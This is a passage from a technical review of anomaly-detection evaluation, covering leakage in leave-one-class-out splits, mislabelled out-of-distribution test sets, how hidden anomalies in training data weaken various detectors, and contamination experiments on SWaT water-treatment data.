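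Anomalies that occur naturally avoid both problems. EngineAD's vehicle faults are one example. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points to MVTec AD and VisA, two image collections of industrial products with defects, as benchmarks with a real-world context. But Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, note that privacy or security often keeps such data from being published. (Developers of language-model monitors have a similar shortage of real incidents, and often elicit misbehaviour instead.)

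### When the held-out class looks normal

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, examined leave-one-class-out splits on three datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (photographs from ImageNet). They represented each image in two ways, as raw pixels and as a short code from a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) trained only on the normal classes. They ran three standard detectors on each representation: distance to the nearest neighbours, local outlier factor, and isolation forest, which gives a high score to points that a few random cuts through the data can separate from the rest.

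Each row of the table covers 30 AUROC values, one for each combination of the ten held-out classes and three detectors. The counts are calculated from the rates that Ascárate and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 0.23 | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
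| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 0.79 | 15 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder | 0.84 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score the held-out class as more normal than the normal images. On Imagenette, many of these values may be only slightly below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with autoencoder codes, at least 14 of the 15 are below 0.45, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

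Ascárate and colleagues propose leakage as the explanation. To measure it, they find each test image's $k$ nearest neighbours in the chosen representation, calculate the fraction that belong to a different class, and average this fraction over all images. Leakage is near 0 if the classes form separate clumps and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are thoroughly mixed. Where leakage is high, many images of the held-out class lie in regions crowded with normal images and get low anomaly scores, while unusual normal images in sparse regions get high ones.

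A small example shows how this pushes AUROC below 0.5. Let the normal data follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the held-out class one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. The normal density falls with distance from zero, so the score $-\log p^+(x)$ rises with $|x|$. The AUROC is then the probability that a random anomaly lies further from zero than a random normal point:

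$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.30$$

This detector knows the normal density exactly, so estimating the density better would not help.

Reversing the scores would work for this held-out class but would ruin the result for any class that the detector already ranked correctly. With CIFAR-10 codes, the cases split evenly between the two, and in real use nobody knows in advance what kind of anomaly will arrive. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that a good AUROC on such a split is weak evidence that a detector can find anomalies in general.

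I think leakage explains only part of this.

If every class had the same distribution, leakage would be at its highest but AUROC would be 0.5. For AUROC to fall below 0.5, the held-out class must also sit in denser regions than the normal data do on average, as in the bell-curve example. In the two Fashion-MNIST rows, for example, leakage is almost the same, but one row has seven inversions and the other has one. Ascárate and colleagues tested only pixels and small autoencoders. A network pretrained on a large image collection may separate the classes much better, and then the same split could be a reasonable test.

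### Difficulty, frequency, clustering and irrelevant features

Emmott and colleagues varied the anomalies on purpose. They took 19 real datasets for classification or regression, divided each into candidate normal points and candidate anomalies, and sampled from these to build 25,685 benchmarks. They controlled four properties:

- Difficulty: a classifier trained with the true labels estimates the probability that each point belongs to the other group, and the benchmark's difficulty is the average.
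- Frequency: the fraction of points that are anomalies, from 0.1% to 10%.
- Clustering: the logarithm of the normal points' variance divided by the anomalies' variance, which is positive if the anomalies are packed more tightly.
- Irrelevant features: extra columns of shuffled values, added until the average distance between points has grown by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

They ran eight detectors on every benchmark and counted 41% of the benchmarks as failed because no detector's AUROC was significantly better than that of a random ranking at the 0.001 level.

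| Property | Setting | Benchmarks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Four levels, easiest to hardest | 28%, 43%, 57%, 75% |
| Frequency | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 73%, 54%, 44%, 24%, 25% |
| Clustering | Scattered, clustered | 37%, 44% |
| Irrelevant features | None, then factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2 | 31%, 38%, 44%, 52% |

As expected, detectors perform worse when anomalies are harder to distinguish from normal points, when the data has more irrelevant features, and when anomalies are clustered. Clustering hurts performance because a detector fitted on clustered anomalies scores them as more normal.

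The frequency row is misleading. Emmott and colleagues capped benchmarks at 6,000 points, so at an anomaly rate of 0.1% there are at most six anomalies, and even a good ranking of six anomalies may fail a strict significance test. They discarded the benchmarks that failed, and the remaining ones were easier when anomalies were rarer. That is partly a selection effect, because a benchmark with six anomalies passes only if some detector ranks them very well. The evaluation was also transductive, so rarer anomalies meant both less contaminated training data and a lower anomaly rate in the test set, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

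To compare the influence of these choices, they fitted a linear model that predicts a detector's performance from the four properties, the source dataset and the detector. They then removed one group of variables at a time and measured how much less variation the model explained. They expressed average precision as lift, its ratio to the value expected from random scores, and transformed both metrics before fitting the model.

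| Removed from the model | Loss in explained variation, AUROC | Loss, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| All four properties | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Frequency alone | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Detector | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The choice of detector mattered less than the choice of dataset on both metrics. Emmott and colleagues call the source dataset the most important variable, which is true for AUROC but not for average precision. Some of the large effect of anomaly frequency on average precision is arithmetic, because a perfect detector has a lift of about 1,000 when 0.1% of points are anomalies but only about 10 when 10% are.

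The properties also changed which detector did best. Isolation forest did best overall, but without irrelevant features, a robust density estimate had the highest average AUROC, about 0.81 against 0.79 for isolation forest. With many irrelevant features, isolation forest led by 0.69 to 0.63. A detector based on the angles between a point and its neighbours did best on highly clustered anomalies. Emmott and colleagues also showed how a researcher could favour a method by choosing datasets. On the four they picked, the density estimate had the highest AUROC and a different detector, LODA, had the highest average precision.

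They also tried a trivial detector that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. Isolation forest's AUROC was only about 11% higher on average than this detector's, and two of the eight detectors did worse than it. A high benchmark score therefore means little without the trivial detector's score on the same benchmark for comparison.

### Anomalies that are really normal

The labels in the examples so far have been right, but in image benchmarks they often aren't. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the test sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 object classes. They count an image as out-of-distribution only if it contains no object from any of those classes, even in the background. They looked at 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones.

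| Supposedly OOD test set | Images containing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from incidental objects, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky".

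These errors can penalise the better model. In one example, a strong network recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and confidently accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network missed the pole and had low confidence, so the benchmark counted its rejection as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, FPR@TPR95 (the share of supposed anomalies accepted) fell by 25.6 percentage points for a simple confidence score and by 33.2 for a stronger method, Mahalanobis distance. They also published NINCO, a replacement test set of 5,879 individually checked images.

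Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, found that the choice of test set can reverse a comparison between detectors. They compared their own detector, COSTARR, with an earlier one, PostMax, on five networks, measuring overall accuracy at a threshold chosen on separate data. COSTARR was more accurate on all five networks when the test set was NINCO, but less accurate on four of them when it was Places. For one of the networks, they looked at the Places images that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted, and found that every one closely resembled ImageNet training images of the predicted class.

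They were judging images that counted against their own method, and they examined disagreements in only one direction, so the check isn't neutral. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had independently found the same problem in Places. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) still uses Places and Textures in what it describes as a widely used standard configuration.

### How wrong labels change AUROC

Suppose a random fraction $\eta$ of the supposed anomalies is really normal, and let $A$ be the AUROC that the detector would get with correct labels. Draw one supposed anomaly and one normal example. With probability $1-\eta$ the anomaly is genuine, and it scores higher with probability $A$. With probability $\eta$ it is normal. Then both examples come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to score higher, and with ties counted as half this contributes $\tfrac12$. Therefore

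$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\eta)A + \frac{\eta}{2}$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.86$, and a perfect detector would get only 0.90. Differences between detectors shrink by the factor $1-\eta$, but the detectors' ranking stays the same.

This assumes that the mislabelled items are typical normal examples. If they are not, let $B$ be the probability that a mislabelled item scores higher than a random normal example. Then

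$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\eta)A + \eta B$$

and the simple formula is the case $B = \tfrac12$. In the example above, the measured AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76, if $B=0$, to 0.96, if $B=1$.

Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues can be used to estimate $B$. They tested EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, with 21 detection methods on the full test sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. The table shows three sets on which the same method had the best AUROC in both the full and cleaned versions. The predictions and the values of $B$ come from the formulas, using the error rates above.

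| Test set | AUROC, cleaned | Predicted for full set if $B = \tfrac12$ | AUROC, full set | Implied $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.983 | 0.70 | 0.946 | 0.92 |
| Species | 0.974 | 0.70 | 0.884 | 0.82 |
| Textures | 0.983 | 0.86 | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The cleaned samples have only 153 to 288 images, so the estimates are rough, but $B$ is clearly far above one half. The mislabelled images contain ImageNet objects but don't look like typical ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the object is small or in the background.

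The AUROC on Places therefore falls much less than the simple formula predicts, but some of the rejections that keep it high may be mistakes, depending on the use. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the best method rejected about 75% of Places, although only 40.5% of Places is free of ImageNet objects. It must have rejected at least 57% of the images that contain one, and those rejections were counted as successes in the benchmark. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, the detector should have accepted these images, but someone sorting photographs by their main subject might be happy to reject a landscape with a tiny aeroplane in it.

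$B$ can also differ between detectors, and this is how a ranking can reverse. If detector 1 is truly better than detector 2, it still gets the lower measured AUROC whenever

$$\eta\,(B_2 - B_1) > (1-\eta)(A_1 - A_2)$$

On Places, where $\eta = 0.595$, the gap in $B$ only has to exceed about two thirds of the gap in $A$. A detector that is good at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes has a low $B$, so it is the one at risk.

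$B$ could fall below one half if the benchmark's makers selected images that a model classifies confidently. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 network confidently assigned to an ImageNet class. For a detector based on that network's confidence, the mislabelled images may score as more normal than average, which would make the measured AUROC even lower than the simple formula predicts.

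Normal test images can be mislabeled too. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to any class. They confirmed 655 as out-of-distribution, found a valid ImageNet object in 962, and could not settle 980. If the 655 were typical anomalies, leaving them among the normal images would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to about 0.944.

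These images are far from typical, though. Rozumnyi and colleagues made them into a separate test set, and at the usual threshold the best method with EVA02-L accepted 65% of them as normal, compared with 17% of NINCO. The images in this set come from the same collection process as the normal data, so a detector can't rely on differences between datasets. But they may be hard mainly because they resemble ImageNet's classes. They got into ImageNet because people mistook them for one of those classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on their original label.

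## How hidden anomalies distort a model of normal data

Bershtman and Cohen note that anomalies hidden in the training set make similar test anomalies look normal. The kind of model the detector fits determines how many hidden anomalies this takes and how far the effect spreads.

### Boundaries that leave some points outside

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the training data in the smallest possible ball. If every training point had to be inside, one far-off fraud would inflate the ball enormously, so the method lets points lie outside it at a price. Marques, Swersky and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection and One-Class Classification*, write the problem as choosing a centre $a$, a radius $R$ and slack variables $\xi_i$ to minimise

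$$R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$, and it is zero for points inside the ball. $C$ is the penalty per unit of slack.

The one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced, looks for a plane that separates most of the data from the origin. With $n$ training points and a setting $\nu$ between 0 and 1, it minimises

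$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

$\phi$ maps each example into a space where a kernel measures similarity. With the usual Gaussian kernel, identical examples have similarity 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between examples grows. Under that kernel, the two methods find the same boundary if their settings match.

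The setting $\nu$ is an upper bound on the fraction of training points that can lie outside. Suppose $m$ points are outside. Lowering $\rho$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ raises the term $-\rho$ by $\delta$, but each of the $m$ points then needs $\delta$ less slack, which lowers the objective by $m\delta/(\nu n)$. If $m$ were larger than $\nu n$, the objective would fall overall, so the original solution could not have been optimal. The same argument applied to $R^2$ shows that SVDD leaves at most $1/C$ points outside its ball.

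These methods therefore allowed for some outliers from the start. In *Support Vector Data Description*, Tax and Duin list robustness against training outliers among the method's features. Platt and colleagues aim for a region where a new point from the same distribution as the training data will fall outside with probability at most $\nu$. That distribution includes whatever anomalies the training data contain.

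Some anomalies must stay inside the boundary or on it when there are more of them than the number of points $\nu$ allows outside. With 1,000 training payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and $\nu = 0.01$, at most ten points can be outside, so at least 40 of the frauds are inside the boundary or on it. Raising $\nu$ to 0.05 would in principle allow all 50 to fall outside. But if the training data turn out to be clean, the boundary will exclude up to 5% of the honest payments, and usually close to 5% in a large sample.

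Clustered frauds can also end up inside when there is room for them outside. The fitted model gives a new example the value

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$$

where $K$ is the kernel, and flags the example if $f(x) < \rho$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$, and every training point outside the boundary carries that maximum weight. If $m$ identical frauds are outside, they alone contribute $m/(\nu n)$ to $f$ at the place where they sit, and this has to stay below $\rho$. With 1,000 payments and $\nu = 0.05$, each carries a weight of $1/50$. If $\rho$ comes out at 0.4, a group of 20 or more identical frauds can't be outside, because their own similarity to one another lifts them to the threshold. A fraud with nothing else nearby gets only 0.02 from its own weight and can stay outside easily.

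The points above apply to the built-in boundary. Someone who ignores $\rho$ and sets a separate threshold relies only on the ranking by $f$, which can remain useful with much more contamination. In the water-treatment tests of *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, for instance, a one-class support vector machine with $\nu = 0.01$ lost little F1 even when attacks made up 9% of its training set.

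Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi$ with weights $W$, and trains it to map the data close to a fixed centre $c$. In the version that Marques and colleagues describe, the network minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \|W_l\|^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. This objective has no slack variables and no $\nu$, so it makes no allowance for outliers. The pull that an example exerts on the network's output grows with its distance from $c$, so a hidden anomaly that starts far out pulls harder than any normal example. A flexible enough network can give way by mapping that anomaly, and anything that resembles it, to the neighbourhood of $c$. (Another version of Deep SVDD brings back the radius, the slack and $\nu$.)

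### A bell curve that stretches

A simpler detector fits a multivariate Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores each example by its squared Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

$D^2$ is the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. Ranking by $D^2$ is the same as ranking by fitted density, because the logarithm of the Gaussian density is $-\tfrac12 D^2$ plus a constant.

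Let the normal data have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set be anomalies with mean $\mu_0 + \Delta$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the two means,

$$\mu_\varepsilon = \mu_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$$

The covariance has one part from the spread within each group and another from the gap between the groups. The normal data sit at $-\varepsilon\Delta$ from the new mean and the anomalies at $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$, so the second part is $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$, which simplifies to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$. Therefore

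$$\Sigma_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_0 + \varepsilon\Sigma_1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term widens the fitted bell curve along the line from the normal data to the anomalies, the direction in which the detector's sensitivity matters most.

Take ten features with mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance, and anomalies with the same spread but shifted by 5 on the first axis. On that axis the fitted variance becomes $v = 1 + 25\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The other nine axes each still contribute 1 on average, so the anomalies' mean squared distance is

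$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = 9 + \frac{1 + 25(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1 + 25\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The table assumes a large training set and sets the threshold so that 95% of normal examples pass.

| Training contamination | Fitted variance, first axis | Anomalies' mean $D^2$ | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 35.0 | 18.3 | 96% |
| 1% | 1.25 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 91% |
| 5% | 2.19 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 62% |
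| 10% | 3.25 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 33% |

At 10% contamination, the average anomaly's $D^2$ is below the threshold, almost entirely because the covariance is stretched. The anomalies' mean $D^2$ would still be 30.3 if only the estimated mean moved, but 17.0 if only the covariance changed.

More extreme anomalies are still hard to detect, because they stretch the curve more. As the shift grows without limit, its contribution to the anomalies' mean $D^2$ approaches $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 9 at 10% contamination. Even infinitely distant anomalies would then have a mean $D^2$ of only 18 against a threshold of about 17, and the detector would miss nearly half of them. Statisticians call this masking, and robust estimates exist largely to prevent it by fitting the mean and covariance to the most tightly packed part of the training set.

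Hidden anomalies on one side of the normal data also make anomalies on the opposite side harder to detect, because they inflate the estimated variance, which applies in both directions. When all the hidden anomalies lie on the positive side of the first axis, 10% contamination lowers the mean $D^2$ of test anomalies shifted by $-5$ on that axis from 35 to 18.6.

### Neighbours that vouch for one another

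Nearest-neighbour detectors don't fit an overall shape to the training data. They usually score a point $x$ by the distance to its $k$-th nearest training point, and some versions average the distances to the $k$ nearest points.

Suppose the training set contains $m$ hidden near-duplicates of one fraud, at a distance $L$ from the legitimate payments, and a new fraud of the same kind arrives. If $m$ is less than $k$, the new fraud's $k$-th nearest neighbour is still a legitimate payment and its score is still about $L$. Once $m$ reaches $k$, the $k$-th neighbour is another fraud and the score drops almost to zero. If the score is instead the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, it declines steadily as $m$ grows, as $(1 - m/k)L$.

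This effect does not depend on the size of the training set. With $k = 5$, five copies of a fraud hide a sixth equally well among 1,000 payments (0.5% of the data) and among a million (0.0005%). Five copies in a million would barely change a Gaussian fit. But a bank that collects more data at a constant rate of contamination also collects more copies of each fraud, so a detector with a fixed $k$ can get worse as its training set grows.

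Local outlier factor (LOF) compares densities and so takes a little more work. Marques and colleagues give its formulas in three steps. Write $d_k(y)$ for the distance from a training point $y$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The reachability distance from $x$ to $y$ is the larger of $d_k(y)$ and the actual distance between them. The local density $\text{lrd}(x)$ is one divided by the average reachability distance from $x$ to its $k$ neighbours $N_k(x)$. The score is then

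$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{lrd}(y)}{\text{lrd}(x)}$$

A score near 1 means that $x$ lies in a region about as dense as the regions around its neighbours.

Let the honest payments have typical reachability distances of $r$, much smaller than $L$. With $m \le k$ copies in the training set, each copy must look beyond its companions to find $k$ neighbours, so its own density is about $1/L$, like that of the new fraud. The remaining $k-m$ neighbours are honest payments with a density of about $1/r$. The score is therefore

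$$\text{LOF} \approx \frac{m}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{m}{k}\right)\frac{L}{r}$$

With $k = 20$ and $L/r = 20$, the new fraud scores 20 if no copies are hidden in the training data, 10.5 if ten are, and 1, low enough to look ordinary, if twenty are.

This is why a small percentage of contamination can badly degrade these methods. In the water-treatment tests, the nearest-neighbour detectors were fitted on 50,000 points, so 1% contamination meant roughly 500 attack records, far more than the number of neighbours each detector used ($k$ = 5 for the plain version and 20 for LOF). Both detectors lost more than half of their F1.

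Detectors for industrial images often use $k = 1$. They cut each training photograph into patches, store a numerical description of each patch, and score a test patch by its distance to the closest stored one. *ProCon* (2026) points out that a single match is then enough for a defect to pass as normal, even if it matches none of the other normal data nearby.

The way such systems save memory makes the problem worse. Many keep only a sample of patches, chosen to cover as much of the variety in the training images as possible, and a hidden defect is likely to be selected because it is unlike everything else. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, compared ways of choosing the patches. A filter that admitted only patches with support from other images removed nearly all the contamination and improved average precision in all 12 comparisons.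 But when they varied how much the filter retained, average precision kept rising as it admitted more patches, even though contamination rose too. The share of anomalies among the stored patches is thus a poor guide to the harm they do, presumably because a stricter filter also discards rare normal patches that the detector needs.

A larger $k$ helps when hidden anomalies form small groups. *ARES* (Goodge, 2022) tested a detector that compares each example's reconstruction error and density with those of its neighbours. With one class of handwritten digits as normal, performance fell less with larger neighbourhoods as contamination increased, because each hidden anomaly had less effect on the average. An example in scikit-learn's documentation sets LOF's number of neighbours to the expected number of anomalies, so that no cluster of them can fill a neighbourhood by itself.

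But this can also make rare normal behaviour look anomalous, because it comes in small groups too. If 30 honest customers pay in an unusual currency, a detector with $k = 100$ treats them much as it would treat 30 copies of a fraud. No choice of $k$ can separate the two groups using distances alone.

Isolation forest avoids the problem by building each tree, a series of random cuts, from a small sample of the training set. The sample is usually only 256 examples, so at 1% contamination it contains two or three anomalies however large the training set is, too few to form a dense group. On Bershtman and Cohen's 47 datasets, going from clean to contaminated training data lowered mean AUROC from 79.6 to 76.4 for isolation forest, from 85.1 to 73.9 for nearest-neighbour distance and from 82.9 to 65.4 for LOF. Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF are more sensitive to small local groups, which is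 why they did better than isolation forest on clean data and worse on contaminated data.

### Networks that learn to copy anomalies

An autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|$. Training minimises the sum of squared errors over all examples, so reconstructing a hidden anomaly well lowers the loss just as reconstructing a normal example does.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest case. It keeps the few directions in which the training data vary most and reconstructs every example from its position along them. Suppose three of ten features have variance 4 and the others variance 1, PCA keeps three directions, and the anomalies are shifted by 5 on one of the low-variance features. By the covariance formula, contamination raises that feature's variance to $1 + 25\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which exceeds 4 only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 14%.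 Below that level, PCA keeps the same three directions as it would on clean data, and the hidden anomalies do little except move the mean slightly. Above it, PCA replaces one of the normal directions with the anomalous one. It then reconstructs the anomalies' shift perfectly, and their errors are no larger on average than those of normal data.

For anomalies shifted by 10, the switch happens at about 3% contamination. As with the Gaussian, the anomalies that should be easiest to detect take the least contamination to hide, because fitting the largest deviations reduces squared error the most.

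A deep autoencoder isn't limited to a few straight directions, and may have enough capacity to memorise individual anomalies. Stopping its training early can help, because the network tends to learn whatever explains most of the total error first. This can be worked out exactly for a network that only multiplies its (centred) input by a matrix $W$. If $W$ starts at zero and follows the gradient of half the mean squared error, the share of an input still missing from its reconstruction after training time $t$, along a principal direction with variance $\lambda$, is

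$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

High-variance directions are learned quickly and low-variance ones slowly. Take the same ten features, with the anomalies shifted by 5, and stop training once the network reproduces 95% of the input along the three main normal directions. With clean training data, 47% of the anomalies' shift is still missing from the reconstruction at that moment, which gives them a visible error. With 1% contamination it is 39%, with 5% it is 19% and with 10% only 9%. Early stopping therefore favours normal data as long as the hidden anomalies are few, and loses its effect when they are numerous enough to dominate a direction of their own. (This network has no bottleneck, so with unlimited training it would learn to copy everything, even from clean data.)

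Real autoencoders behave less neatly than the simple model. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) trained one on contaminated data for only ten iterations. After each iteration they measured the cosine similarity between every example and its reconstruction, then calculated how much the changes in similarity fluctuated. On most datasets the anomalies fluctuated differently from the normal examples and ended up in sparse regions of the resulting distribution. The separation was poor on a network intrusion dataset, and it broke down when contamination was high, as expected from the simple model. These measurements are evidence that anomalies behave differently early in training, but they don't establish that the network learns normal examples first, because an example's reconstruction can fluctuate without being poor.

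Some newer detectors combine reconstruction with a search through the training data, which exposes them to contamination in both steps. In *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2024) built a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that hides some of an example's features and predicts them from its other features and the entire training set. To test it, they created an artificial dataset in which anomalies were perfectly separable from normal points, then trained the model on 900 normal points and up to 100 anomalies.

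F1 stayed close to 100% up to about 2% contamination, and AUROC did so up to about 5%. At 10% contamination, F1 had fallen to just under 50% and AUROC to 87%. The scores fell much less for an ordinary transformer that predicted the hidden features without using the training set as a reference. Thimonier and colleagues suggest that anomalies harm their own model both during training, when the network learns to reconstruct them, and at test time, when the model can use them to predict a new anomaly's hidden features. The comparison fits this account, but a more direct test would be to train the model on contaminated data and then give it only clean data as a reference at test time. This would show how much of the loss comes from the use of contaminated reference data.

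### When contamination does little

In most of the cases so far, the hidden anomalies resembled both each other and the anomalies to be detected. Without either similarity, the same number of hidden anomalies can be almost harmless.

Go back to the Gaussian with ten features and 10% contamination. Keep the anomalies at a distance of 5 from the centre, but scatter them evenly in all directions instead of shifting them all along one axis. Their average position is now the centre, so the fitted mean doesn't move. Their squared shift of 25 is divided among ten axes, which adds 2.5 to their variance on each, and the fitted covariance becomes

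$$\Sigma_\varepsilon = (1 + 2.5\varepsilon)I$$

At 10% contamination this is $1.25I$. Every squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1.25, for normal examples and anomalies alike, so the ranking does not change. With the threshold reset to pass 95% of normal examples, recall stays at 96%, compared with 33% when the anomalies were clustered. A user who kept the old threshold of 18.3 would lose some recall, but only because that threshold is now too high.

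Scattered anomalies also do less harm to the other detectors. A nearest-neighbour detector with $k$ above 1 is little affected, because isolated anomalies aren't close neighbours of one another. In a one-class support vector machine, they don't raise one another's scores above the threshold, although they still use up some of the limited share of training points left outside the boundary. They don't add enough variance in any one direction for PCA to keep that direction, and an autoencoder would have to memorise each one separately. The exception is a memory of image patches with $k = 1$, where a single hidden defect is enough to make a similar defect look normal.

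Scattered anomalies are also easier to remove than tightly grouped ones. Bershtman and Cohen's detector, for example, gives less weight to training points that are far from their neighbours. Anomalies in a tight group are close to their neighbours, so methods like this help least with them, even though they do the most harm.

Hidden anomalies also do little harm to the Gaussian detector when the test anomalies are unlike them. Suppose the hidden anomalies are clustered at 5 on the first axis, at 10% contamination, and the test anomalies lie at 5 on the second. The test anomalies' mean $D^2$ is 34.4, against 35.0 with clean data. The detector loses nearly all its sensitivity along the first axis but almost none in the other directions. For nearest-neighbour methods the affected region is even smaller, since it covers only the area around the hidden group, while the Gaussian's extends along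 the whole axis on both sides of the centre.

How often real contamination meets these conditions depends on its source. Unrelated typing errors in a database are probably scattered. Anomalies cluster when a fraudster repeats a trick that works, a sensor fails the same way every week, or an intruder's script runs for an hour, and the next incident may well resemble the last. Experimenters usually draw hidden and test anomalies at random from one labelled pool, which makes the two groups as similar as possible. That is a fair test for a bank facing a fraud it has already missed many times, but it exaggerates the harm from contamination for a bank that mainly fears new kinds of fraud.

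## How much detection is lost in experiments

In experiments, detectors trained on contaminated data have lost anywhere from none to nearly all of their detection ability. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, found almost that whole range in a single experiment with eleven detectors and one dataset.

### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

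The data come from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant used for security research. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) reports that the plant ran normally for seven days and then under 36 different attacks over four days, some meant to overflow tanks and others to burst pipes.

Ozbek and colleagues used 449,919 readings with 44 features each, 12.1% of them from attacks. They split the readings at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained only on the normal readings. They then contaminated the training set in three ways, each time adding or altering a number of readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of its clean size. Random injection added random attack readings, similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, and feature noise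 slightly altered some of the normal readings.

The validation and test sets kept their correct labels. For every trained model, the researchers picked a threshold that gave a high F1 on the validation set and applied the same threshold to the test set. The last column below shows the largest loss over all twelve combinations of method and amount. For 1% random injection, the paper gives exact figures for only four detectors.

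| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 with 1% random injection | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.305 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 | 0.660 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | | 0.182 |
| Robust Gaussian | 0.726 | | 0.126 |
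| One-class SVM | 0.814 | | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | | 0.045 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | 0.771 | | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | | 0.000 |

(The LSTM autoencoder reconstructs windows of 30 consecutive readings. The others judge one reading at a time.)

The three detectors at the top all rely on a reading's nearest neighbours. They were among the five best on clean data, but each lost more than half its F1 at 1% contamination. In their worst conditions they scored 0.20 to 0.22, no better than the 0.22 that flagging every reading would score.

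Isolation forest lost no detection in any condition, but it missed 42% of the attack readings even when trained on clean data. An operator with perfectly clean data would do better with local outlier factor. If 1% of the data might be attacks, PCA or the one-class support vector machine looks safer.

Feature noise made little difference to any detector. But the noise's standard deviation was only 15% of each feature's own, so this result is little evidence of how the detectors would handle badly corrupted sensors.

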